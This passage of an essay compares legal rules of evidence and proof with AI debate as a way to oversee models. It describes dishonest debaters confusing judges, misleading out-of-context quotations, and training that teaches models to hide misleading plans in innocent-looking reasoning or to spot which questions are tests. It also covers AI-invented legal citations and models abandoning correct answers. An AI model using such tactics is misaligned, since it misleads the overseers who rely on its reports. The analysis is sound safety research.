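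A party may also prove the contents of a very large set of records with a summary or calculation, if the other side can inspect the originals. The judge need not read 10,000 invoices if the buyer's accountant has added them up and the supplier's accountant can check the sum. This closely resembles the ledger debate, and both depend on an opponent who can tell which figure is false.

A judge can appoint a special master to handle part of a case, such as a long set of accounts. In a lawsuit by victims of torture and killings under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, a special master examined a random sample of 137 out of 9,541 claims and recommended rejecting six. A sample like this can estimate how common errors are without identifying every one. That works for a total made up of many claims, since a few mistakes barely change it. But if a conclusion required all 9,541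 claims to be true and one was false, the sample would have a 1.4% chance of including it.

Court-appointed experts are better suited to technical flaws. In the 1990s a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that the implants caused disease of the immune system or connective tissue. A juror who trusts the more impressive of two opposed experts might do better to trust a neutral one. But the neutral expert may decide the case in practice, which would leave the opposed experts without much of their purpose. An AI developer may also have no neutral adviser who knows enough. Hans proposes tutorials for jurors on the science in dispute, which would leave the decision with them. A debate judge could have a tutorial too, if someone other than the debaters wrote it.

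Some courts, notably in Australia and England, question opposing experts together so that each can respond to the other at once. Susman and Jolly recommend a related practice for jury trials, having the two experts testify back to back instead of days apart. Joint questioning should make a technical flaw easier to recognise, because jurors hear the mistake and the correction together. However, much of the support for it comes from judges and experts who have used it and liked it, which does not establish that it leads to more correct decisions.

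Before they testify together, the experts often write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. If a flaw in an argument is technical or takes a lot of work to find, they will usually name it there. An expert who thinks there is a flaw but can't find it could write only that she accepts every step she has checked and still rejects the conclusion. A judge who reads this knows that further questioning is unlikely to find the flaw, and has to decide which side should lose if it isn't found.

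## Who should win when the judge is unsure?

Courts use the burden of proof to settle in advance which side loses if the evidence leaves a question open. It has two parts. The burden of production is a duty to bring enough evidence to make the claim worth considering. If the buyer offers nothing to show that the director signed before 1 March, the trial judge can end the case without hearing from the supplier or asking the jury. The burden of persuasion matters at the end of the trial. If the jurors still can't say when the director signed, the party with this burden loses.

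A party who wants something from the court usually carries both burdens, but the law makes exceptions. American employers must pay overtime to many workers, for example, and an employer who claims that a worker is exempt has to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) concerned how strong that proof must be. The Court chose the least demanding of the three standards that American courts commonly use:

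- **Preponderance of the evidence.** The claim must be more likely true than false. This is the usual standard in civil cases.
- **Clear and convincing evidence.** Civil courts demand this only when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in certain other rare cases. A state needs it to end a parent's rights over a child, for instance.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt.** Prosecutors must meet this standard in criminal cases. Lawyers often put it at 90% or 95%, although most courts refuse to give jurors a number.

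Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that civil-law countries, including most of continental Europe, do not clearly separate the standard of proof for criminal cases from the one for civil cases. He also finds that scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to why the standards should be as strict as they are.

### From error costs to a threshold

The usual justification compares the costs of two mistakes. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is true with probability *p*. If she accepts it, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of C_FP (the cost of a false positive). If she rejects it, she makes a mistake with probability *p*, at a cost of C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Accepting is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which means when

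*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) derives the same rule in terms of odds.

For criminal trials, lawyers often cite William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* call this the most famous expression of this weighing of harms. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. At exactly that confidence, acquitting eleven similar defendants would free ten guilty people to spare one innocent person.

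The threshold for conviction depends only on how harmful a wrongful conviction is relative to a wrongful acquittal, so doubling both harms leaves it unchanged. Kaplow observes that high stakes, which lawyers often cite to defend the strict criminal standard, make wrongful acquittals worse too.

The judge's confidence must also be accurate. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues tended to be overconfident when their confidence was high. If a judge like this reports confidence above a threshold of 0.91, the actual probability that the verdict is correct may be below it.

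### Claims with several parts

Suppose the buyer must prove both that the director signed before 1 March and that the supplier's promise covered this kind of contract. The jury thinks each is 70% likely, and the two are independent. Each meets the preponderance standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It gets worse as a claim gains parts. For example, three independent parts at 60% each have a joint probability of about 22%.

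Courts ask whether the claimant has proved each element, which suggests that the buyer should win. If the whole claim had to exceed 50%, he would have to prove each element to about 71%. Cheng finds it odd that the supplier could raise the standard of proof on the signature just by disputing another element.

Cheng's solution is to drop the threshold and compare the two sides' accounts of what happened. The jury's beliefs leave four possibilities:

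| | The promise covered the contract | The promise did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed before 1 March | 49% | 21% |
| Signed later | 21% | 9% |

The buyer's account is more than twice as likely as any other, so the buyer wins. The supplier may not add up the three possibilities that favour him, because Cheng expects him to offer one account of the events. He can say "signed later" without naming a date, since Cheng allows a party to be vague within one element of the claim, but he can't say "either he signed later or the promise didn't cover it".

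This rule leads to more mistakes. In 100 cases like this one, the buyer would win every time, although the supplier should have won about 51. With three parts at 60% each, the court would be wrong in 78% of cases. Cheng concedes that a court trying to maximise social welfare would almost certainly not assess each story in isolation. He defends the rule by arguing that a court may be looking for a single stable account of what happened.

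Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two scholars of evidence law, also think jurors compare explanations, but deny that they use probabilities to do so. On their theory, called relative plausibility, a civil claimant wins if the best available explanation of the evidence supports the claim. A prosecutor wins if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and none on which he is innocent. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* defends this method against Cheng and Kaplow, arguing that it matches how people naturally reason and fits the rest of the law.

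Schwartz and Sober reply that relative plausibility does not avoid the conjunction problem. If "plausible" means "probable", an explanation that needs two facts is still less plausible than either fact alone. If it means something else, the theory's defenders have to explain how jurors should combine the plausibility of several facts. The theory may well describe what jurors do, but it offers little that a developer could implement in a program.

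The same difficulty arises in debate. If debater A gives the buyer's two-part answer and debater B only has to deny it, B is defending everything outside the top left box of the table and should win by 51% to 49%. If B has to give a specific alternative, A should win by 49% to 21%. A critic who only has to say that a solution is wrong therefore has an easier job. An experimenter can avoid the problem by pairing a right answer with a wrong one, but outside an experiment both debaters' answers may be false.

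### Verdicts that change behaviour

The threshold formula is meant to minimise the harm from deciding a fixed set of cases. Kaplow objects that the law exists largely to influence what people do before any case begins. People who expect courts to catch wrongdoers are less likely to do wrong, but people who fear being punished by mistake may stop doing useful things. For example, doctors may avoid high-risk patients. Kaplow would set the standard of proof by weighing the wrongdoing it deters against the useful activity it discourages.

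A stricter standard of proof can produce more false convictions if it weakens deterrence and so increases crime. Suppose that the police charge one innocent person for each crime. If there are 100 crimes and courts convict 5% of innocent defendants, they convict five innocent people. If a stricter standard lowers that rate to 3% but doubles the number of crimes, they convict six.

Courts would struggle to apply Kaplow's approach because they seldom know how many crimes a change in the standard would deter. A developer, however, could train one model under each of two standards and compare the results. Kaplow writes about legal systems, but his argument fits training even better than trials, because the purpose of a training signal is to change the model's later behavior.

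An example that Cheng takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky helps to show the difference. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was blue, in a city where only 15% of cabs are blue. The probability that the cab was blue is 41%. Cheng argues that courts tend to ignore such base rates because they start both parties at even odds.

The same arithmetic applies if an AI critic replaces the witness. A model's solutions are right 85% of the time, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 solutions, it objects to 12 wrong ones and 17 right ones, so a solution it objects to again has a 41% chance of being wrong.

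| What the judge does | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Follows the critic | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A judge who wants to make the fewest mistakes should accept every solution. But this would teach the model nothing, because every solution would earn the same reward. A judge who follows the critic makes more mistakes, but is 60 percentage points more likely to reward a correct solution than an incorrect one. Starting from even odds may therefore be an advantage in training. After training, someone deciding whether to rely on a particular solution should take the base rate into account.

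Starting from even odds also lets Cheng explain why courts distrust what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats as a key challenge to probability thresholds. In the standard puzzle, a blue bus forces a driver off the road, and the only evidence against a company is that it runs 80% of the town's blue buses. Cheng compares how likely this evidence would be if the company's bus were responsible with how likely it would be if another company's were. The company would run 80% of the buses either way, so the evidence is almost as likely in both cases, and the driver loses. In a debate, "models like my opponent are usually wrong about contracts" is the same kind of evidence. It may be true, but if a judge rewarded it, debaters would have less reason to look at the contract.

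### Four ways to judge a debate

The table compares four rules for a debate in which the judge ends up 60% confident in debater A's answer. Irving and colleagues proposed that the debater who says the most useful true thing should win, and also that one exposed flaw should lose the debate. Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic score. The rule of positive proof applies the legal burden of proof to debate, with a threshold of 0.91. The weaknesses in the last column follow from the incentives, and experiments have tested only some of them.

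| Judging rule | Result at 60% confidence | What it rewards | What a debater could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | A wins outright | Beating the other answer | A judge who has to guess |
| Logarithmic score | A gets −0.74 and B gets −1.32 | Moving the judge's probability | The large gain from turning a likely defeat into a draw |
| Any exposed lie loses | Depends on whether either debater has exposed a lie | Claims that survive attack | Vague claims and false accusations |
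| Accept only positive proof | A's answer fails | Claims the judge can check | Trivial answers, or invented doubts |

Picking the better answer works well if a good answer is available, because a debater who gives a poor one lets the opponent win with a better one. But if the winner always gets the full reward, a verdict reached at 51% confidence earns the same reward as one reached at 99%, so a debater with a false answer can win about half its debates by confusing the judge completely. Picking the better answer also produces a winner when both answers are bad. Cheng notes that a court faced with two ridiculous stories finds for the defendant, even if the plaintiff's story is the better one. A debate judge could similarly be allowed to reject both answers.

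Under Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score, the judge gets log₂ of the probability she gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she chose to continue the debate. This gives her a reason to be honest about her doubts. If she is 70% sure, she can expect a score of −0.88 by saying so, but about −2.0 by claiming to be 99% sure, because a wrong verdict would then lose her 6.6 points. The deduction for continuing encourages her to stop once another round is unlikely to teach her much.

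Each debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for the length of the debate, because a penalty would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

Logarithmic scoring suits debaters less well than it suits judges. Suppose a clear debate would leave the judge 90% confident in the true answer, but the dishonest debater can confuse her enough to lower that to 50%. The dishonest debater gains 2.32 points by doing so, while the honest debater would gain only 0.85 by clearing up the confusion. The two scores also don't add up to a constant, since they total −2 if the judge ends at 50% and about −3.5 if she ends at 90%. Two copies of one model could therefore get a higher combined score by leaving her undecided.

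Michael and colleagues' debaters were people competing for places on a leaderboard, so their experiment could not show whether a trained model would learn this. A developer could avoid the problem by scoring the judge logarithmically and rewarding each debater in proportion to the probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer. The two debaters' rewards would then always add up to the same total, so the dishonest debater would gain as much from confusing the judge as the honest debater would gain from removing that confusion.

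A rule that any exposed lie loses the debate discourages debaters from adding false claims to a strong case, but it also punishes honest mistakes. A debater that makes 30 claims, with a 2% chance of a mistake in each, will make at least one mistake in about 45% of debates. Debaters would learn to make fewer claims and to word them so vaguely that nobody can prove them false. They would also learn to accuse each other of lying, unless they had to prove their accusations. A developer who wants useful answers would have to reward debaters for making specific claims.

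Requiring positive proof would make debaters look for evidence that the judge can check. A demanding standard also suits training if, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75.

Rejecting correct answers still does harm. Many training algorithms compare the reward for each answer with the average for other answers to the same question. If the judge rejects a correct answer and accepts an easier but less useful one, the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer again. This is a version of Kaplow's chilling effect. The model may learn to say that the contract has a date on it, which it can prove, instead of saying when the director signed. Its opponent needs only to keep the judge's confidence below the threshold, and can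 do so by raising insincere doubts.

### Who should carry the burden?

Irving and colleagues let debaters argue about a proposed action as well as a question. Kaplow's comparison with medicine shows why one rule, such as requiring an AI system to prove its proposal safe before anyone acts on it, will not fit every action. Nobody would say that surgeons should operate whenever a disease is more than 50% likely, or that they should leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy patient an operation. The right threshold depends on how much the treatment helps people who need it and harms people who don't. Kaplow considers the analogy close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, and approving an AI system's action is a decision of that kind.

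Suppose an AI system proposes to delete old records. Deleting them loses £100,000 if some turn out to matter, while keeping them unnecessarily costs £1,000. The formula gives a threshold of 99% confidence that none of them matter, so the system should carry a heavy burden of proof. Now suppose it proposes to stop a pump it thinks is about to fail. A needless stop costs £2,000 and a failure costs £50,000, so the operator should stop the pump if the chance of failure is above about 4%, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to keep it running.

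Changing the action can also change the threshold. If the system moves the records to cheap storage, from which staff can recover them for £500, a mistaken approval costs £500 instead of £100,000. A mistaken refusal still costs £1,000, so the threshold drops to 33%. Someone other than the debaters should set these costs, because otherwise a debater could choose its own standard of proof.

A court must decide who pays, but the user of an AI system often doesn't have to accept or reject its answer. Someone reading about the signature can instead learn that the judge was 70% confident and apply their own threshold. That may be enough for someone choosing which file to open first, while someone about to sue may want more.

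The burden of proof can shift from claim to claim within a debate. In Shin's model of arbitration, the arbitrator rules against the party who would probably have had proof if its claim were true. Suppose debater B says that another message ties the e-mail of 2 March to the supply contract, and A says that no such message exists. One verified quotation would prove B right, but proving A right would require showing the judge the whole archive. Both debaters have read the archive, so B should carry the burden, and the judge should take B's failure to quote the message as evidence that there isn't one.

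This works less well if B searches poorly, or if the evidence is spread across hundreds of messages and will not fit in a quotation. In either case, B may be unable to show evidence that exists, so the judge can infer little from B's silence.

### True claims that nobody can prove

A buyer who paid in cash and lost the receipt will lose his case if he has to prove that he paid. He then has to pay again, even though the court has not found that he failed to pay. Clermont (2018) argues in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* that fact-finders should start with no belief either way and leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence is poor. A juror might give 0.3 to the claim that the buyer paid and 0.1 to the claim that he didn't, leaving 0.6 uncommitted. A single probability cannot express this uncommitted belief, so a judge who has seen strong evidence on both sides and a judge who has seen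 nothing may both report 50%.

A debate judge could have a third verdict, "not proved", as well as "proved" and "refuted", but the developer would have to choose a reward for it. Suppose a proved answer earns 1, a refuted answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If "not proved" also earns 0, a debater with a false answer will try to make the debate too confusing to settle, because 0 is better than the −1 for being refuted. If "not proved" earns −0.2, a model that knows a true answer but cannot prove it is better off saying "I don't know".

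If the judge cannot tell a true claim that can't be proved from a false claim whose flaw is well hidden, no threshold will let the true one win and make the false one lose. This problem arises with long arguments that contain one hidden error, and also with true claims that can't be proved because a receipt was lost.

Evidence from outside the debate, such as a model's track record, may help an unsure judge. People may trust an experienced engineer's opinion of a bridge because of her record, even if she can't justify it step by step. A developer could likewise test a model on 1,000 bridges whose condition inspectors have already established. If the model is right about 900 of them, a judge who can't follow its argument about a similar bridge still has some reason to think there is a 90% chance its opinion is right. The record is a much weaker guide when the new bridge has a design nobody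 has tested, or when the model can tell which bridges are part of the test.

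## Which rules of evidence would help an AI debate?

Courts are wary of judging a claim by the record of the person who makes it. The trial judge might refuse to let the supplier's lawyer tell the jury that the director had lied about other contracts, because jurors could give the old lies too much weight. A developer could borrow such rules for debate by training debaters not to make arguments that a court would exclude, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the debate judge reads them.

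The rules that transfer best concern the form of evidence, such as showing the original words with enough context. Software can apply many of these without deciding who is right. A rule against misleading arguments needs a mediator to recognise them, and the mediator will make mistakes. If 10 of 100 statements are misleading, a mediator that removes 80% of the misleading statements and 10% of the honest ones will remove 8 misleading statements and 9 honest ones. Training debaters to avoid misleading arguments has the same problem, because something must still detect violations, and a debater trained to win will learn to word its arguments so that the detector misses them.

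A more basic objection is that evidence rules may not help courts find the truth. They may have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and their drafters may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad verdicts. Defenders of the rules reply that the US Federal Rules of Evidence list "ascertaining the truth" as a goal, that they admit most relevant evidence, and that most exceptions guard against known weaknesses in human reasoning. The legal system mostly pursues its other goals elsewhere, for example through time limits on lawsuits.

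This reply explains the purpose of the rules but doesn't show that they work. Courts seldom learn that a verdict was wrong, so they have had little chance to correct a rule that causes errors. A developer can run debates on questions with known answers, with and without a rule, and keep the rule only if it helps the judge answer more of them correctly.

Privileges are an exception that developers can set aside, because a debater has none of the relationships that privileges protect. A court won't make a lawyer reveal what her client told her in confidence, or in many cases make one spouse testify against the other, even when that evidence would help the court find the truth.

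| Federal rule | What it requires | Nearest rule for a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (401) | Evidence must make a fact that matters more or less probable | Statements must bear on the question |
| Unfair prejudice and confusion (403) | The judge may exclude relevant evidence likely to do much more harm than good | Remove repetition and emotional appeals |
| Hearsay (801–807) | Witnesses generally may not repeat what others said outside court to prove that it is true | Prefer quotations to a debater's own account |
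| Authentication (901) | A party must give some proof that an item is what the party says it is | Check quotations against the source |
| Original documents (1002) | A party proving what a document says must normally produce it | Show the words themselves |
| Completeness (106) | If one party shows part of a statement, the other may have the rest shown at once when fairness requires it | Show the surrounding text |
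| Expert testimony (702) | An expert's methods must be reliable | Test the debater on similar questions |

### Should the judge simply hear everything?

Jeremy Bentham thought courts excluded far too much evidence. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued for what lawyers now call free proof: the court should hear all relevant evidence unless getting it would cause more delay, expense or distress than it is worth, and then decide how much weight to give it. English courts at the time did not let the parties to a lawsuit testify, on the grounds that parties had a reason to lie. Bentham answered that an interested witness may still tell the truth, and that a judge who knows of the interest can allow for it. Parliament dropped the ban in the mid-nineteenth century. A similar ban would make AI debate impossible, since both debaters have an interest in the verdict.

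Free proof works only if the judge can give weak evidence little weight. Suppose the supplier has e-mails in which the director insults the supplier's staff. A juror who is 50% confident that he backdated the contract should perhaps move to 55% after reading them, but they make her so angry that she moves to 75%. If she never sees them, she stays at 50%, which is 5 points too low rather than 20 points too high. Rule 403 lets the trial judge exclude such evidence, but only if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value.

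Inadmissible evidence is much harder to counteract once jurors have heard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such evidence still affected verdicts after a judge had told jurors to ignore it, although it could help if the judge gave a reason. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), mock jurors ignored an incriminating recording if the judge said it was unreliable, but not if he said the police had obtained it illegally.

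These jurors seem to have cared more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rules. This suggests that a debate judge would ignore an argument more readily if told that it was unreliable. But removing the argument beforehand is safer, and it is easier in a written debate than in a courtroom, where a witness can blurt something out before a lawyer can object.

Training gives developers another reason to exclude evidence. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they showed the judge the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. A judge who could see the delay might have been right more often. But if an AI debater lost reward for answering slowly, it would learn to lie quickly, and the judge would be relying on a clue that no longer worked.

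A mediator also needs to know how sure it must be before removing something. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed two standards for trial judges. Evidence would count as relevant if a jury could reasonably find that it makes a disputed fact more or less probable. On most other preliminary questions, the party offering the evidence would have to show that the necessary facts were more likely true than not. The low standard for relevance suits debate too, because a mediator who knows less than the debaters may not see why a message about a courier matters until three turns later.

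Software could enforce some parts of Rule 403 without such judgement. It could remove the bold type and capital letters that the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments used to pressure the judge, and reject a quotation the debater had already used.

### Verified quotations

If the office manager says she watched the director sign, the supplier's lawyer can question her about what she saw. If she says a colleague told her that the director signed, the colleague may have been mistaken or lying, and the lawyer cannot question him or her. This is the main reason for the hearsay rule. The rule has many exceptions, such as one for routine business records, because firms have their own reasons to keep those accurate.

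A debater's summary of an archive raises a similar worry, because the judge has not read the archive. In court, the rule on original documents requires the document itself, so that nobody has to trust another person's memory of the wording. Verified quotations likewise give the judge of a debate the archive's exact words. Khan and colleagues' software also marked the quotations that failed its check. A debater could still invent a quotation, but the judge would see that it had failed.

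A ban on unquoted claims would go too far. Debaters need their own words to explain how several passages fit together, and Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Their screen also listed both debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge follow how the passages fitted together.

Suppose the buyer's archive contains a letter that the director wrote on 5 March:

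> I told them on 2 March that I had not signed the supply contract. That was a bluff to get an earlier delivery date. I had signed it on 26 February.

Debater B, who argues that the letter's writer signed in March, quotes 36 characters of the letter, "I had not signed the supply contract". The software finds those words in the letter and highlights them. The quotation is accurate, but the judge now believes the opposite of what the letter says.

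Debater A can reply with the full passage, which at 147 characters fits within the 250-character limit that Michael and colleagues set for quotations, but this leaves A only 103 characters for other quotations in that turn. The judge may also end the debate before A replies, and stopping too early contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts in their experiment. A completeness rule would let A have the rest of the passage shown beside B's quotation from the start, without using up A's limit.

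The developer could make this automatic by having the software show 150 characters on each side of every quotation. That would be enough for this letter, and it would also work in consultancy, where no opponent can ask for the rest. It would fail if the director had admitted the bluff in a separate letter. To cover that case, the developer would have to let A request passages from elsewhere, but limit those requests so that A could not bury B's quotation under pages of irrelevant text.

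Completeness does not help when the source itself is false. The director's message of 2 March would pass every check because it is genuine, the software can match every word, and the judge can read it in full. But the director was lying when he wrote it. The experiments with stories mostly avoided this problem because the text of a story determines what is true in it, whereas an archive is only evidence of what happened outside it. A character in a story may lie, but the debaters can usually find out from the rest of the text.

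The archive might also contain forgeries. The federal rule on authentication requires only enough evidence for a jury to find the item genuine. Video and audio fabricated by AI, known as deepfakes, make this standard harder to rely on. At the committee's meeting in October 2026, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. Yet only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

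The committee has drafted a rule in case the problem grows. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. Honest parties would therefore not have to prove a video is real just because an opponent calls it fake. Debaters need the same protection, because a debater facing a damaging document has every reason to call it a forgery and loses nothing by doing so.

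### Fabricated citations

Without automatic checks on quotations, lawyers who use AI tools have submitted AI-generated errors to courts. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin recorded 574 American cases with such errors in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. By October, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) cited a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month. These totals include only errors that somebody noticed and recorded, and courts may have become better at noticing them.

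LawDistrict, a legal services company, sorted 3,609 such errors into types. The last column of the table shows which types automatic checks like those in debate experiments could catch.

| Error | Share | Could software catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% | Yes, by looking it up |
| The case exists but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | No, someone has to read and understand it |
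| The filing quotes words that are not in the opinion | 20% | Yes, by comparing the text |

Simple checks could therefore catch nearly three-quarters of the recorded errors. Filings probably misdescribe real cases more often than the remaining quarter suggests, because a judge can find out in a minute that a case does not exist but may need an hour to see that a description is unfair. In a debate, the opponent is responsible for finding unfair descriptions.

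One lawyer in a New York trademark dispute had AI tools review his brief three times and never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He cited another invented case in a later filing, while the court was considering how to respond to the earlier ones. The court entered judgment against his client without a trial, and later ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The AI reviews were no substitute for looking up the cases, and an AI critic that argues about a quotation without access to the source may be no more useful.

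Lawyers cite earlier cases to argue about the law, so the rules of evidence do not govern these citations. Other rules already require lawyers to check what they file. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) notes that a separate committee planned to consider in October whether to require a specific certification about AI from lawyers, and that the committee's papers recommended against it. Punishing people afterwards is a weak remedy, since 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, many of whom may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case. A program that rejects false quotations before anyone reads them works whether or not the writer fears being caught.

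### Cross-examination

The hearsay rule rests on a belief that cross-examination exposes errors. John Henry Wigmore praised cross-examination as a legal engine for discovering truth. His claim is about witnesses as well as jurors, since it assumes that a mistaken or lying witness should give something away under questioning. Psychologists have tested how cross-examination affects witnesses who were initially right.

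In *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, Zajac and Hayne (2003) took children aged five and six on a surprise visit to a police station. When an interviewer later challenged their accounts as a defence lawyer might, most of the children changed at least one answer, and they abandoned correct answers as well as wrong ones. Valentine and Maras (2011) found in *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony* that cross-examination also made adults' accounts of a filmed incident less accurate.

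Both studies show that a witness who gives way under questioning may have been telling the truth. They do not show that cross-examination does more harm than good in court, because the witnesses had no reason to lie and Wigmore was thinking partly of liars. A cross-examiner with a document can show the jury which answer is right, but one with only leading questions, which suggest the answer the lawyer wants, may wear the witness down.

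AI models can give way in the same way. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) tested ten language models by challenging them after they had answered a question. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell. Those models are old, and none had been trained for debate. A debater that loses reward for abandoning a correct answer should learn to stand firm, but it would learn to do so on false answers too.

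Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their words meant. Suppose debater A says a contract was "finalised" on 26 February. If debater B shows that nobody signed it that day, A can reply that "finalised" meant the two firms had agreed the text. If B instead shows that the text changed in March, A can say the word meant the director had signed. Each reply sounds reasonable on its own.

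Barnes and Christiano's rule lets B question a copy of A that has seen the debate only up to the word "finalised". B asks the copy whether the director had signed by then. The copy argues for A, but it hasn't seen B's later objection, so it can't choose whichever meaning would best answer that objection. If it says yes, the judge can hold A to that answer, and if it refuses to say, the judge learns that the claim was vague from the start.

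Courts can only approximate this. A lawyer can question a witness under oath before trial and later point out any contradictions, but the witness may reread the transcript before testifying. The judge can keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify. Nobody can question the office manager as she was on 27 February, before she had spoken to a lawyer. In an AI debate, the software can restore an earlier state of a debater exactly, and B can question several copies in case one misreads the question.

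This form of cross-examination tests whether A is consistent. It does not help against a false claim that A has stated clearly and stands by, or an error that neither debater can locate.

### Experts and machines

Under Rule 702, a court must find that an expert's evidence will help the fact-finder, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI tool must also show that the tool is reliable. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers the tool's output through someone who knows nothing about the tool, such as a technician who ran a facial-recognition program and printed the result.

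The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by holding machine-generated evidence to the same standards when no expert presents it. The members voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, and the public could comment from August until February 2026. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would hinder the use of ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts it would require. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

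In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to "artificial intelligence". The new version would normally require an expert and make parties give notice before using AI evidence. But the committee chose to hear from technical experts before republishing it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. At the October meeting, the invited experts struggled to say what separates AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

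Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead treat the statements of AI systems as hearsay. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No rule squarely prevents this testimony today, although the officer usually could not repeat a bystander's conclusion that the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements through the hearsay exceptions they already apply to people's statements.

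The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI process. Debate makes questioning possible, since the model is available and an equally able opponent can challenge it. But Michael and colleagues point out that language models sometimes give misleading explanations of their own reasoning. Asking a model which page supports its claim may therefore reveal more than asking how it reached its conclusion.

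The notes to the revised draft of Rule 707 suggest what a developer could ask about a debater: whether its training data suit the question, whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions, and whether the opponent has access to the system. Self-play fully meets the last condition because the opponent is the same model. Under the notes, a court could also accept a system that nobody can explain if tests show a low error rate. Such tests work for facial recognition because testers know whose face is in each picture. Developers most want debate for questions whose answers nobody can check, so they would have to test debaters on easier questions.

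Lawyers have begun to demand records of how experts use AI. In a case over a factory explosion in Houston, an engineer testifying for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT during his deposition, without a court order. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that he had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, though nobody can say how much those pages contributed. In a case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an expert to disclose her prompts, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it.

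The equivalent in a debate would be to show each debater's private reasoning to its opponent, since a plan to mislead the judge might appear there in plain words. This could catch dishonest debaters early in training. But if debaters lose reward when their reasoning exposes them, training could teach them to write reasoning that looks innocent, just as an expert who expects to hand over his prompts will word them more carefully.

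## Do judges favour the true account or the more convincing one?

Rules of evidence control what reaches the judge, who must then decide which account to believe. An AI debater's reward depends on that decision, so training will favour whatever the judge finds convincing. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey therefore propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Jury research and AI debate experiments give some evidence of how often that answer is true.

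### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Witnesses give evidence in pieces and out of order, and sometimes nobody saw the crucial moment. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, argue that jurors cope by building a story, a sequence of events linked by causes and motives. Jurors take some events from the testimony and infer others from what they know about similar situations and about what a complete story contains.

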